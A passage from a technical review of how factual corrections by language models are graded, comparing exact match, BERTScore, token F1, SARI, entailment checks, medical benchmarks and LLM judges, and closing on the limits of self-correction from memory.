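Exact match is easiest to justify for planted errors, where the original wording serves as the reference answer. The error's position is also fixed, which limits how much a correction can vary.

A sentence with a natural error has no correct original to compare against, so someone has to write the reference correction. An editor could often repair the sentence in several ways or would need to rebuild it. Exact match against one person's version would then partly measure whether two editors prefer the same wording.

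An early experiment on news summaries, *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2020), used both kinds of error. Its goal was to correct summaries that disagreed with the source article. Such disagreements are failures of faithfulness, not necessarily factual errors in the sense used here. The researchers took correct summaries and replaced a name, number, date or pronoun, usually with another of the same type from the article. They then trained BART, a language model from 2019, to restore the original summary from the altered one and the article.

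The model exactly restored 62.13% of 5,780 new summaries with planted errors. Cao and colleagues also ran it on 503 summaries written by other programs, and 62 of those summaries disagreed with their article. These summaries had no reference corrections, so the researchers read the results themselves and found that the model had corrected 11 of the 62, or 17.74%.

The two percentages differ in both data and scoring, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of either alone. But the strictness of exact match cannot explain why the second figure is lower, because only the planted errors had to be corrected with the original wording. For the second figure, the researchers could accept any wording that agreed with the article. If they had judged the corrections of the planted errors the same way, that score would probably have been above 62%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation,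 because even with only 62 summaries, the second figure's margin of error extends only from about 10% to 29%.

The more likely reason is that the natural errors differed from those the model had trained on, while the errors in the first test were the same kinds of replacement as in training. One natural error was the summary "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition". According to the article, 147 people had died and 19 were in critical condition. The model changed 147 to 19 but left the 142 students in, so the summary was still wrong. Replacing a single item, as in training, could not have corrected it.

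The same experiment shows that exact match can exaggerate the damage a corrector does. Of the 441 natural summaries that already agreed with their article, the model changed 39. One change turned "Slager is now charged with murder" into "Michael Slager is now charged with murder", which is just as accurate. Cao and colleagues found that only five of the 39 changes had introduced an error, a misjudgment rate of 1.1%. Requiring an exact match would have raised the rate to 8.8%. The same problem arises in experiments where a model revises its own answers. If the model changes a correct "2021" to "in 2021", exact match counts the new answer as wrong.

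## BERTScore: how it is computed and why a wrong fact can score high

Exact match gives "osmotic balance" the same zero as "photosynthesis". Similarity scores avoid this by giving partial credit. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the most widely used similarity scores, for grading machine translations and image captions. But wrong facts also get partial credit, often a lot, which is a drawback when measuring factual correction.

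### From two texts to one number

BERTScore first splits the reference and the model's output into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network such as BERT, a language model from 2018, then assigns each token a contextual embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. For example, "cell" gets different numbers in a sentence about biology than in one about prisons. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT with 24 layers. They take embeddings from layer 17 because scores from that layer agreed best with human ratings.

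Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings u and v are:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in u and v, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Next, the program pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching. Each token takes its best partner regardless of position, and several tokens can share one. The program then averages the similarities in both directions:

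recall R = (sum of each reference token's highest similarity to any output token) ÷ (number of reference tokens)

precision P = (sum of each output token's highest similarity to any reference token) ÷ (number of output tokens)

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Recall falls when the output leaves something out, and precision falls when it adds something. Zhang and colleagues generally recommend F1.

There are two optional steps. The first gives rare words more weight:

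weight of a token = −log(share of the reference texts that contain it)

A token that occurs in every reference text gets a weight of 0. Weighted recall is the sum of each reference token's weight times its highest similarity, divided by the sum of the weights.

The second step is rescaling. Raw scores could in theory range from −1 to 1, but in practice they fall in a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences for each language and network, and used the average as a baseline b:

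rescaled R = (R − b) ÷ (1 − b)

They rescale precision and F1 in the same way. For one German-to-English translation system, they report a raw F1 of 0.9433 and a rescaled F1 of 0.6642, which implies that b is about 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences therefore score about 0.83 before rescaling and about 0 after it.

### A worked example

The similarities in this example are invented. The reference is "Cells copy their DNA before they divide into two." and a model writes "RNA" instead of "DNA". If each word and the full stop is one token, there are ten tokens. The nine unchanged tokens match their counterparts at 0.98 rather than 1, because their embeddings also reflect the changed word nearby. "RNA" matches "DNA" at 0.80. Precision, recall and F1 are then all

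(9 × 0.98 + 0.80) ÷ 10 = 0.962

The sentence is false, but its score drops by less than 0.04. If the program compares only "your RNA" with "your DNA", the score is (0.98 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.89.

The table also shows the effects of the optional steps. In the weighted score, "DNA" and "RNA" count five times as much as any other token. The last column rescales the unweighted score with b = 0.83.

| Texts compared | Unweighted | Weighted | Unweighted, rescaled |
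|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-token sentence, one wrong token | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Two-token term, one wrong token | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

### Why the scores are high

In a long text, most of the score comes from words unrelated to the error. With the same invented similarities, one wrong token in an answer of 130 tokens would give a score of 0.979.

The wrong word itself also gets a high similarity. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so words that fit the same gaps end up with similar embeddings. Opposites and members of the same category, such as DNA and RNA, often fit the same gaps. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a translation program changed "happiness" to "anger" in the tweet "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!"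 The mistranslation had a BERTScore of 0.85, and a plot of the embeddings showed the two words close together. This is a serious problem for factual correction, because a plausible error usually replaces a word with another that fits the same gap.

Numbers cause a different problem because a tokenizer may split "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", and none of these pieces has an embedding for the whole value. BERTScore then matches the pieces one by one, as if they were ordinary words.

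Finally, the narrow range makes every raw score look high. When the baseline is 0.83, a raw score of 0.85 is close to what unrelated sentences get.

### Wrong days and wrong percentages

Zhang and colleagues themselves reported that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors. They took 560 machine translations, each paired with a reference, and ranked the pairs from most to least similar, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. In one pair, about Hungary closing its border with Serbia, the reference had Monday night and the translation had Tuesday. People ranked this pair 413th, but BERTScore ranked it 135th. In another, the reference had "the German language" and the translation had "English". People ranked that pair 558th, and BERTScore ranked it 131st.

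BERTScore also ranked a translation with the correct height low. The reference "One was a man of about 5ft 11in tall" and the translation "One of the men was about 1,80 metres in size" give the same height. People ranked this pair 124th, while BERTScore ranked it 551st, near the bottom.

Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, took 9,227 sentences from company filings, financial news and social media and changed one number at a time, leaving the rest of the sentence the same. Some changes were random shifts of different sizes, and others followed rules, such as adding a decimal or multiplying by ten. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to screen out implausible results.

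Huang and colleagues' simplest example is a pair of sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20%, which had a BERTScore of 0.97. In another, "Revenue increased by 4%" was more similar to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). They suggest that "4" matches "40" because the two share a digit. But in their breakdown "40" is a single token, and the network does not receive the digits inside a token as input. A more likely explanation is that both numbers occur in similar contexts, while "3.56" is split into extra tokens that have no good match in the other sentence.

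BERTScore's accuracy depended strongly on the kind of comparison. It ranked the version with the closest number above the one with the most distant number in 92% of cases for random changes and 83% for rule-based ones, where guessing would give 50%. A harder test used two unrelated sentences, each paired with a copy in which a number had been changed. BERTScore gave the higher score to the pair with the smaller change in 67% of cases for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones. FinBERT, a version of BERT further trained on financial text, did about as well on all of these tests.

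Huang and colleagues describe the 48% as near-complete failure, but the result may be partly due to how they measure the size of a change. They subtract one number from the other, so a change from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as larger than a change from 2 to 8. Their definition also ignores units. One of their rules turns "110 million" into "0.11 billion", which would count as a change of almost 110 although the amount is the same. BERTScore could therefore lose points for treating equal amounts as similar.

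### Whether the right answer still scores higher

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to rank systems, and for that purpose a high score for a wrong answer does no harm if the right answer scores higher. BERTScore ranks systems very well. For 16 systems that translate German into English, average BERTScore had a correlation of 0.999 with human ratings, compared with 0.971 for BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences. Agreement on single sentences was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. A value of 0.55 means that BERTScore and people agreed on the order of roughly 78% of the pairs they compared.

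A right answer that repeats the reference word for word gets a score of 1, so no wrong answer can score higher. Exact match already marks such answers correct, so BERTScore is only worth using if it also ranks correct paraphrases above wrong answers.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged good translations and summaries in controlled ways and checked whether the average score fell. They also increased the damage step by step, and a measure failed if its score did not keep falling. BERTScore passed most of the tests, including one that negated sentences. The tests are fairly easy to pass, because a small drop in the average is enough, and individual wrong texts may still score higher than right ones.

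BERTScore failed a test in which He et al. cut off the ends of news summaries. Recall fell, but precision rose, and F1 did not go down. They suspect that the openings of different summaries of an article resemble each other more than the endings do. Recall alone was also unreliable, rising from 0.266 to 0.332 when they submitted the whole article as its summary, although F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065. They warn against reading too much into such failures, since BLEU passed all their translation tests yet agrees less well with human ratings.

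Shortening matters for factual correction because a model can delete a false detail instead of correcting it. Suppose the reference is "Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2021" and the invented similarities from before apply. A sentence with "2020" in place of "2021" scores (6 × 0.98 + 0.80) ÷ 7, or 0.954. If the model deletes the date, precision is 0.98. If the best matches for "in" and "2021" each have a similarity of 0.70, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.938, so the shortened sentence scores lower than the false one even though it is true.

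Karpinska, Raj and colleagues came closer to testing the defense in *DEMETR* (2022). They took machine translations into English that they had checked by hand and introduced one error into each, such as an opposite, a negation, a wrong name or a wrong number. One changed "unable to relieve the pain" to "unable to relieve the pleasure". The reference was a separate human translation, so neither version matched it exactly. They tested 14 measures on 31,000 examples and counted how often each scored the unaltered translation higher. Measures based on neural networks, including BERTScore, did much better than those that compare strings. However, the measures sometimes distinguished poorly between minor errors, such as missing punctuation, and serious ones, such as a wrong number. BERTScore was relatively insensitive to changes of gender.

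In this design, the right and wrong versions share all their other words, which makes the comparison easier. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, let the wording of the right answer vary more. They used German sentences with two correct English translations and one or two wrong ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and the other had to score higher than every wrong one. For "Ich habe mich konzentriert", the correct translations are "I focused" and "I've been concentrating". One of the wrong translations, "I have focussed", looks more like "I focused" than "I've been concentrating" does.

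BERTScore passed in 75.5% of cases and BLEU in 36.2%. Since 71% of the examples had two wrong translations, random scores would pass about 38% of the time, so BLEU did no better than chance. BERTScore passed in 85.7% of cases involving names and technical terms but only 42.9% of those involving function words, such as prepositions, though some of these categories contain only a few examples. Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore usually detects a wrong content word but is less sensitive to small errors, especially when the wrong text closely resembles the reference.

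A text with a planted error that the model fails to correct is of this kind, because it repeats the original except for the changed term. But a good correction in new words may score quite low. In a second dataset, Hanna and Bojar found that pairs of correct translations of the same sentence had an average rescaled score of only 0.587. By comparison, the false sentence about RNA in the worked example would get 0.78.

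Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested single-word changes by editing 100 restaurant reviews by hand. They made two versions of each review, one with the opinion reversed and one with a less serious change. For a review that calls a pizza "the best", the version with "the worst" scored 0.86, while a version that changed "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" scored 0.90. Across all the reviews, the less serious change scored higher on average, but by at most 0.03, so many individual pairs could be in the wrong order. Some of the less serious changes also introduced factual errors, such as changing "horrible to us" to "horrible to him". The experiment therefore compares bad errors with milder ones more than wrong answers with right ones.

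To count corrections, a researcher has to choose a score above which an answer counts as correct, and that threshold has to work for every item. Even if BERTScore always gave the right answer to an item a higher score than the wrong one, there might be no such threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, any threshold low enough to accept the correct height in metres would also accept Tuesday for Monday. Saadany and Orăsan report a similar case with tweets, where a translation with "anger" instead of "happiness" scored 0.89, while one that conveyed the right feeling but changed "Sweetie like clouds" to "My love is like clouds" scored 0.52.

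Averaging the scores avoids the need for a threshold, but it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model restores 28 of 100 terms exactly and its other answers average 0.80, for an overall average of 0.856. A second model restores only 10, but its other answers resemble the references more closely and average 0.86, for an overall average of 0.874. The second model ranks first with about a third as many corrections.

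### What rescaling and weighting can fix

Rescaling makes a score easier to read, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking. It subtracts one constant from every score and divides the result by another, so if "Tuesday" scored above the correct height before rescaling, it still will afterwards. Rescaling also moves the threshold along with the scores.

Weighting can change the order, and it helps when the wrong word is rare and the rest of the sentence is ordinary. In the worked example, it lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.92. No weighting could lower it below 0.80, the similarity of the wrong word. Weighting also lowers the scores of correct synonyms. If "balance" matched "equilibrium" at 0.80, "osmotic balance" would lose as much as a wrong term with the same similarity. Weighting may do harm with negations, because "not" is common and would get a low weight.

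Zhang and colleagues tested weighting on pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore gave a random pair with the same meaning a higher score than a random pair with different meanings 68.5% of the time without weighting and 69.3% with it. Guessing would give 50%, and BLEU reached 52.7%. Weighting could not be expected to help much here, since both sentences in a pair contain the same rare words. The result matters for factual errors because some consist of two swapped terms. For example, one error in ReFACT's prompt for planting errors exchanges "equator" and "two rotational poles".

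In Zhang and colleagues' translation experiments, weighting sometimes helped slightly and sometimes not at all, and they left it out of most later tests. It helped more with image captions, where the correlation between recall and one human measure rose from 0.888 to 0.917.

### The scores in ReFACT

Wang and colleagues computed BERTScore for ReFACT's correction test but did not list the scores in their results. They report only that several models scored above 0.85 despite very low exact match, and that plausible but false statements also did so in a preliminary analysis. They do not say which network they used or whether they rescaled the scores, in either the main text or the appendices.

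A score of 0.85 is hard to interpret without these details. A raw 0.85 from RoBERTa-large rescales to about 0.11, a little above the level of unrelated sentences. If the 0.85 is already rescaled, the raw RoBERTa-large score would be about 0.97, close to the score for identical text. With the multilingual version of BERT that Zhang and colleagues used for German, a raw 0.85 would rescale to about 0.61. These conversions are rough for ReFACT because the baselines come from whole sentences and may not suit terms of one or two words.

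According to the prompt in the appendix, models should return only the replacement terms. If Wang and colleagues compared these terms with the original ones, long shared text cannot explain the high scores. The more likely causes are repeated words such as "your", the similarity of related scientific terms, and the narrow range of raw scores.

Exact matches also raise the average. GPT-4o restored 28% of the terms word for word, and each of these would score 1, so its other answers would need to average only 0.79 for an overall average of 0.85. Some of those other answers were probably right too. A high BERTScore next to a low exact-match score therefore does not prove that BERTScore was wrong. The preliminary finding about false statements is better evidence, but Wang and colleagues do not report how correct answers with different wording scored on the same items. If those scored 0.95, for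 example, BERTScore could have separated them from the false ones, even though the false ones also scored high.

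## Other ways to grade a correction

Exact match rejects many correct answers, and BERTScore gives high scores to many wrong ones. Other methods count shared words, test whether one text implies another, check each claim separately, or use a language model as the judge.

### Counting shared words

Token F1 gives partial credit for the words that an output shares with the reference answer:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the output

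recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

Token F1 combines precision and recall the same way as BERTScore's F1. If the reference is "your DNA" and a model answers "DNA", precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so token F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. ROUGE-1 counts the same overlap, usually for whole sentences or summaries, and some researchers report only its recall. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighboring words.

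SARI, a metric from research on sentence simplification, compares the output with both the uncorrected text and the reference. It averages an F1 score for the words the output keeps, an F1 score for the words it adds, and the precision of its deletions. The reference determines which words the model should have kept, added and deleted.

The table shows scores for four outputs for the ReFACT item in which "your RNA" had replaced "your DNA". The SARI column uses a simplified version of the metric that counts only single words and gives 0 for additions or deletions if the model made none. The full version also counts longer word sequences.

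| Output | Exact match | Token F1 | SARI (single words) | Correct in meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| your DNA | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| DNA | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | yes |
| your genome | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | yes |
| your RNA (uncorrected) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | no |

A grader that compares meanings should reject only "your RNA". "Your genome" is debatable, because the sentence says there is "a very small chance" of a copying error, and cells often make at least one when copying the whole genome. But the same objection applies to "your DNA".

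Token F1 gives "your genome" and "your RNA" the same score because each shares only the word "your" with the reference, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. SARI separates them because leaving the wrong word in place lowers the score. For "your RNA", the model kept two words and should have kept one, which gives a keep score of 0.67, and the add and delete scores are 0. But SARI gives no credit for adding a correct word that is missing from the reference. "Your protein" would get an overall score of 0.67, the same as "your genome" and more than the correct answer "DNA".

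Thorne and Vlachos compared such scores with human judgments of whether a system had corrected a claim. SARI correlated with the judgments at 0.91 and ROUGE-1 at 0.88, but the single-word version of BLEU correlated at only 0.05. These correlations appear to be calculated across whole systems, not individual corrections. The part of SARI that scores kept words had the highest correlation, 0.93, although it gives no credit for supplying the right fact. This is probably because some systems garbled the claims. People found fewer than half of the outputs intelligible for three of the ten systems, and an unintelligible output automatically counted as uncorrected.

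SARI was less reliable for systems with similar scores. One system filled in blanks in the claims without seeing any evidence. It had a SARI of 0.438, and people judged that it had corrected 15.0% of the claims. Another system, which saw evidence, had a slightly lower SARI of 0.426, but people judged that it had corrected 23.9%.

### Entailment and separate claims

An entailment check uses a classifier to decide whether one text implies another. Wang and colleagues used one to discard synonyms when they built ReFACT, and a similar check could grade corrections. The result depends on which text must imply the other. "Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2021" implies "Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics", so a check that only tests whether the reference implies the output would accept a model's deletion of the date. Requiring the output to imply the reference as well would reject the deletion,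 but it would also reject a correction that adds a true detail, such as the month.

The classifier can also compare the output with evidence, so it doesn't need a reference answer. But it would then accept "France is a republic" as a correction of "France is in South America", because the evidence supports it.

Scores for longer texts often check each claim separately. FActScore, which Wang and colleagues list among earlier benchmarks, splits a text into short statements and checks them against retrieved documents. The result is

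factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the output

"Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2020" contains one true claim about the host and one false claim about the date, so its factual precision is 0.5. Changing the date to 2021 raises it to 1, but so does deleting the date. To tell the two edits apart, a researcher also needs the share of the reference's claims that the output contains, which is 1 for the correction and 0.5 for the deletion.

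Adding true claims raises factual precision too. A text with one false claim out of four scores 0.75. If a model adds four true claims and leaves the false one in place, the score rises to 0.875.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that padding and rewording also affect metrics that do not count claims. They tested six metrics that rate whether a summary is faithful to its source, rather than whether it is factually accurate. For each faulty summary, they had a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also used GPT-4 to reword summaries without changing their meaning. A good metric's score should change after the correction but not after the rewording.

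Scores on one metric, QuestEval, did not meaningfully improve after corrections. SummaC, which is based on entailment, and two models trained to rate texts, UniEval and AlignScore, were too sensitive to harmless rewording. Scores on some metrics changed more after rewording than after a real correction. GPT-4 may have changed the meaning of some summaries by mistake when rewording them, but Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare. Adding random sentences from the source to a faulty summary also raised its score on most of the metrics, often by as much as a correction would have. If a model rewrites a whole paragraph, a higher score on such a metric may therefore come from the new wording or the added text.

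### Medical corrections

Medical benchmarks combine several of these scores. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,848 clinical texts, just over half of which have one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. A model has to decide whether a text contains an error and, if so, identify the faulty sentence and rewrite it. The score for the rewritten sentence is the average of ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a text compared with a reference.

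In one text, the faulty sentence is "Doxycycline is prescribed after physical exam", and the reference correction replaces doxycycline with itraconazole. The difference matters to the patient because doxycycline treats bacterial infections and itraconazole treats fungal ones. If a model replaced doxycycline with another wrong drug, five of the six words would still match the reference, giving a ROUGE-1 of 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. That is higher than the average of 0.69 across the whole test for OpenAI's o1-preview, the model with the best corrections. "The physician starts the patient on itraconazole" has the right drug but would score only 0.15, because itraconazole is the only word it shares with the reference. BERTScore would not reliably fix these scores, because drug names occur in similar contexts.

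Sometimes the right answer does score higher than the uncorrected sentence, but only slightly. In another text, the reference diagnosis is "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", a rare immune disease also called X-linked agammaglobulinemia. Several models used the second name and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. With "X-linked" counted as one word, their correction gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.94. The original sentence, with the wrong diagnosis "common variable immunodeficiency", would get 0.86.

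Writing style can affect a correction's score more than medical accuracy does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at finding the faulty sentence, but its average correction score of 0.28 was the lowest. In the immune disease example, it named the right diagnosis and then added an explanation, which lowers precision. Two doctors scored 0.45 and 0.71 on the same test, and the lower-scoring doctor wrote longer corrections. Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that doctors still outperform the models, but o1-preview's correction score of 0.70 was close to one doctor's and far above the other's. We can't tell from these scores whether o1-preview or one of the doctors made the most correct changes.

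MEDEC computes the correction score only when both the model and the reference provide a correction, so a missed error does not lower it. *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) gives missed errors a score of 0. Its benchmark has 663 Japanese texts, and 458 English texts taken from MEDEC. Suppose one model corrects 40 of 100 faulty texts with an average score of 0.80, and another corrects 90 with an average of 0.70. The first model scores higher under MEDEC's rule, 0.80 to 0.70, but lower under MedRECT's, 0.32 to 0.63.

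The zeros can cause a different problem with BERTScore. Iwase and colleagues do not rescale it, so almost any sentence gets a fairly high score. On the Japanese texts, GPT-4.1 found the faulty sentence in 52.6% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 42.2%, but DeepSeek-V3 had the higher average BERTScore, 0.624 to 0.429. This is probably because GPT-4.1 more often marked a faulty text as correct and got a zero, while DeepSeek-V3 got a fairly high score even when it rewrote the wrong sentence.

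Neither benchmark's correction score penalizes changes to texts that were already correct. Iwase and colleagues trained one model for the task. Under MEDEC's rules, it found the faulty sentence in 90.6% of the faulty texts, compared with 76.7% and 64.6% for the two doctors. Its correction score was also higher. But it was right about whether a text contained an error only 62.0% of the time, compared with 81.3% and 68.9% for the doctors, because it flagged correct texts as faulty more often. A doctor using this model would have to reject many unnecessary corrections.

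Iwase and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores do not directly measure clinical correctness or safety. In one example, a dying patient says "I want to end it all", and the reference has the physician invite the patient to talk about these feelings. GPT-5 had the physician first check for suicidal intent and make sure the patient was safe. This is medically defensible but shares little wording with the reference. Two clinicians reviewed every text in the newer *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but it has the same problem because it scores corrections with ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT.

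### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can recognize that "Bruton" and "X-linked" name the same disease. It has to get the fact right itself unless it is given a reference answer, in which case it only has to check whether the two answers mean the same thing.

When GPT-4o had to choose between a correct ReFACT answer and its altered version, without being told which was the original, its accuracy was 0.60. This is evidence about judging without a reference, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding from it that LLM judges may be unreliable for factuality in general. With the original answer as a reference, GPT-4o might still have recognized that "your genome" matches "your DNA" in the sentence about copying.

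Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured the difference directly. They graded a model's answers to mathematics problems with a program that checks whether two expressions are equal, and compared this with the verdicts of LLM judges. Their measure of agreement, Scott's π, corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

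DeepSeek-V3 had a π of 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. On science and general knowledge questions, which people graded, recent judges with a reference agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. When strong judges had no reference, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers.

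These results apply to questions with only one correct answer, though it may be phrased in different ways. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the original questions, partly because some had several possible answers. The human graders also used the reference answers, so their agreement with the judges shows only that the judges can tell whether an answer matches the reference, which may itself be wrong.

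Other recent comparisons with people vary more:

- *Single facts:* In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with reference answers agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% for questions with several. The sample contained 50 answers per model for each type of question.
- *Common misconceptions and other errors:* *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gave GPT-4o both the correct answer and an incorrect one. It agreed with two human raters on 90.2% and 86.0% of 235 responses, while the raters agreed with each other on 95.7%.
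- *Law:* In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with official answers agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's responses. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it did the opposite.

The legal judge was too strict, partly because it rejected answers that were accurate but less specific than the reference. People accepted 72.0% of the answers, so the judge wrongly rejected 10.8 ÷ 72.0, or 15%, of the correct ones. It wrongly accepted 0.9 ÷ 28.0, or about 3%, of the incorrect ones. The effect of such mistakes depends on how many answers are correct:

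measured share correct = true share × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true share) × false acceptance rate

If a model corrected 28% of its errors, a judge with these rates would report about 26%. A judge that accepted every correct answer and 20% of the incorrect ones would report 42%. When most corrections fail, accepting even a modest share of wrong answers can greatly overstate how many errors the model corrected.

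Older judges were also less reliable on long answers. In 2023, Wang, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare answers to questions from Natural Questions with the reference answers. Its verdicts matched human judgments for 93.6% of the short answers from one question-answering system but only 69.5% of the longer ones from Bing Chat. Also on Natural Questions, BERTScore with a threshold of 0.5 matched human judgments in 67.5% to 76.0% of cases, depending on the system that wrote the answers. Simple string matching did better, at 80.3% to 89.7%, although a different threshold might have improved BERTScore's results.

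### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A language model used as a judge may ignore the reference if it contradicts what the model has learned. Ramprasad and Wallace found signs of this when GPT-4o-mini rated summaries against altered Wikipedia articles. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true summary that was unsupported by the article above a false but supported one. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

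Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. In the harshest version, the replacement came from another question, so "Joyce John II" could replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy then fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing. The judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

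*Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may make this bias worse, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest decline when information in its prompt contradicted its own knowledge. But that decline was in a task about that knowledge, not in grading. The small drop for GPT-5 in Lee and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence about judges.

For factual correction, the bias matters less than GPT-4o's drop suggests, because most reference answers are true. Rejecting an absurd reference can even be right if the goal is to find out whether a correction is true. A more serious risk is that the judge shares a false belief with the model it grades and therefore accepts that model's mistake. Lee and colleagues also examined questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference. The judges graded about as accurately with that reference as with one that matched their own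 answer. This suggests a judge can often follow a correct reference even when it would have answered wrongly itself. But the judge may hold such mistaken beliefs only weakly, and answers about facts that changed after its training could be harder to grade.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges given only a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out. Combining several judges' verdicts does not help if they all make this mistake.

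### Which graders complement each other

| Grader | What a high score or acceptance shows | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The output has the reference wording | Rejects correct answers in other words |
| Token F1, ROUGE-1, SARI | The output shares words or edits with the reference | Gives a high score despite one wrong word |
| BERTScore | The output resembles the reference | Gives a high score to a plausible wrong fact |
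| Entailment from evidence, factual precision | Evidence supports what the output says | Accepts deletions and changes of subject |
| LLM judge with a reference | The output probably means the same as the reference | Rejects correct answers that the reference omits |
| LLM judge without a reference | The judge considers the output true | Accepts errors that the judge cannot recognize |

Exact match works well with an LLM judge that has the reference. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, so the judge needs to grade only the outputs that do not match. For GPT-4o's corrections in ReFACT, the judge would grade the 341 terms that exact match rejected, and people could check a sample of its verdicts. A researcher could also use that sample to measure the judge's two error rates, then use them in the formula above to estimate the true share of correct answers.

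Without a reference answer, graders need to check both that evidence supports the correction and that the correction still addresses the original claim. For a claim about where France is, these checks would reject "France is in Asia", which is false, and "France is a republic", which is true but irrelevant. If a corrector also receives correct texts, researchers need to report how often it damages them, because scores on faulty texts can't measure this.

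Averaging ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, as MEDEC does, adds much less. All three measure similarity to the same reference sentence, so they can all give a high score to a sentence in which only the drug is wrong.

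## Revising an answer from memory alone

In intrinsic self-correction, any correct fact in the revised answer has to come from what the model learned in training.

### The missing-knowledge argument

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer in the first place. For facts, the question leads to a short argument:

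1. A revision without outside information can draw only on the question, the first answer and what the model learned in training.
2. If the model never learned the fact, none of these contains it.
3. The model can then give the right answer only by guessing.

The first premise follows from the definition of intrinsic self-correction. The second needs an exception, because a model can infer some facts from others. A model that never learned what year the Tokyo Games took place may still have learned that the organizers planned them for 2020 and postponed them by a year, and it could then infer 2021.

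How much the argument limits correction depends on how many errors come from missing facts. Let u be the share of wrong answers for which the model lacks the fact, g the chance of guessing it, and r the chance that a revision recovers a fact that the model does have. Then

correction rate = u × g + (1 − u) × r

For a free-form answer, such as a name or a date, g is usually close to 0. If the model lacks the fact for 70% of its wrong answers, it can correct at most about 30% of them, even if it recalls every fact it has.

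### Facts that a model has learned but does not recall

The main objection is that u may be small. Models usually choose each token partly at random from the likely ones, so a wrong year can appear even if the right year was almost as likely. A second attempt might then produce the right one.

A different question can also lead a model to recall a fact that the first question did not. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a model asked for politicians born in New York might list Hillary Clinton, yet correctly answer "Chicago" when asked where she was born. Checking each name is easier than producing the list, and Kamoi and colleagues consider such lists one of the few cases where models can correct themselves without help.

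The format of an answer can affect a model's score. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, answered 10.7% correctly with a plain prompt but only 5.1% when it had to put its answer in a marked field. It had therefore probably learned some of the facts that it failed to give in the marked field. However, the plain prompt also allowed longer answers, which may have been easier to grade as correct.

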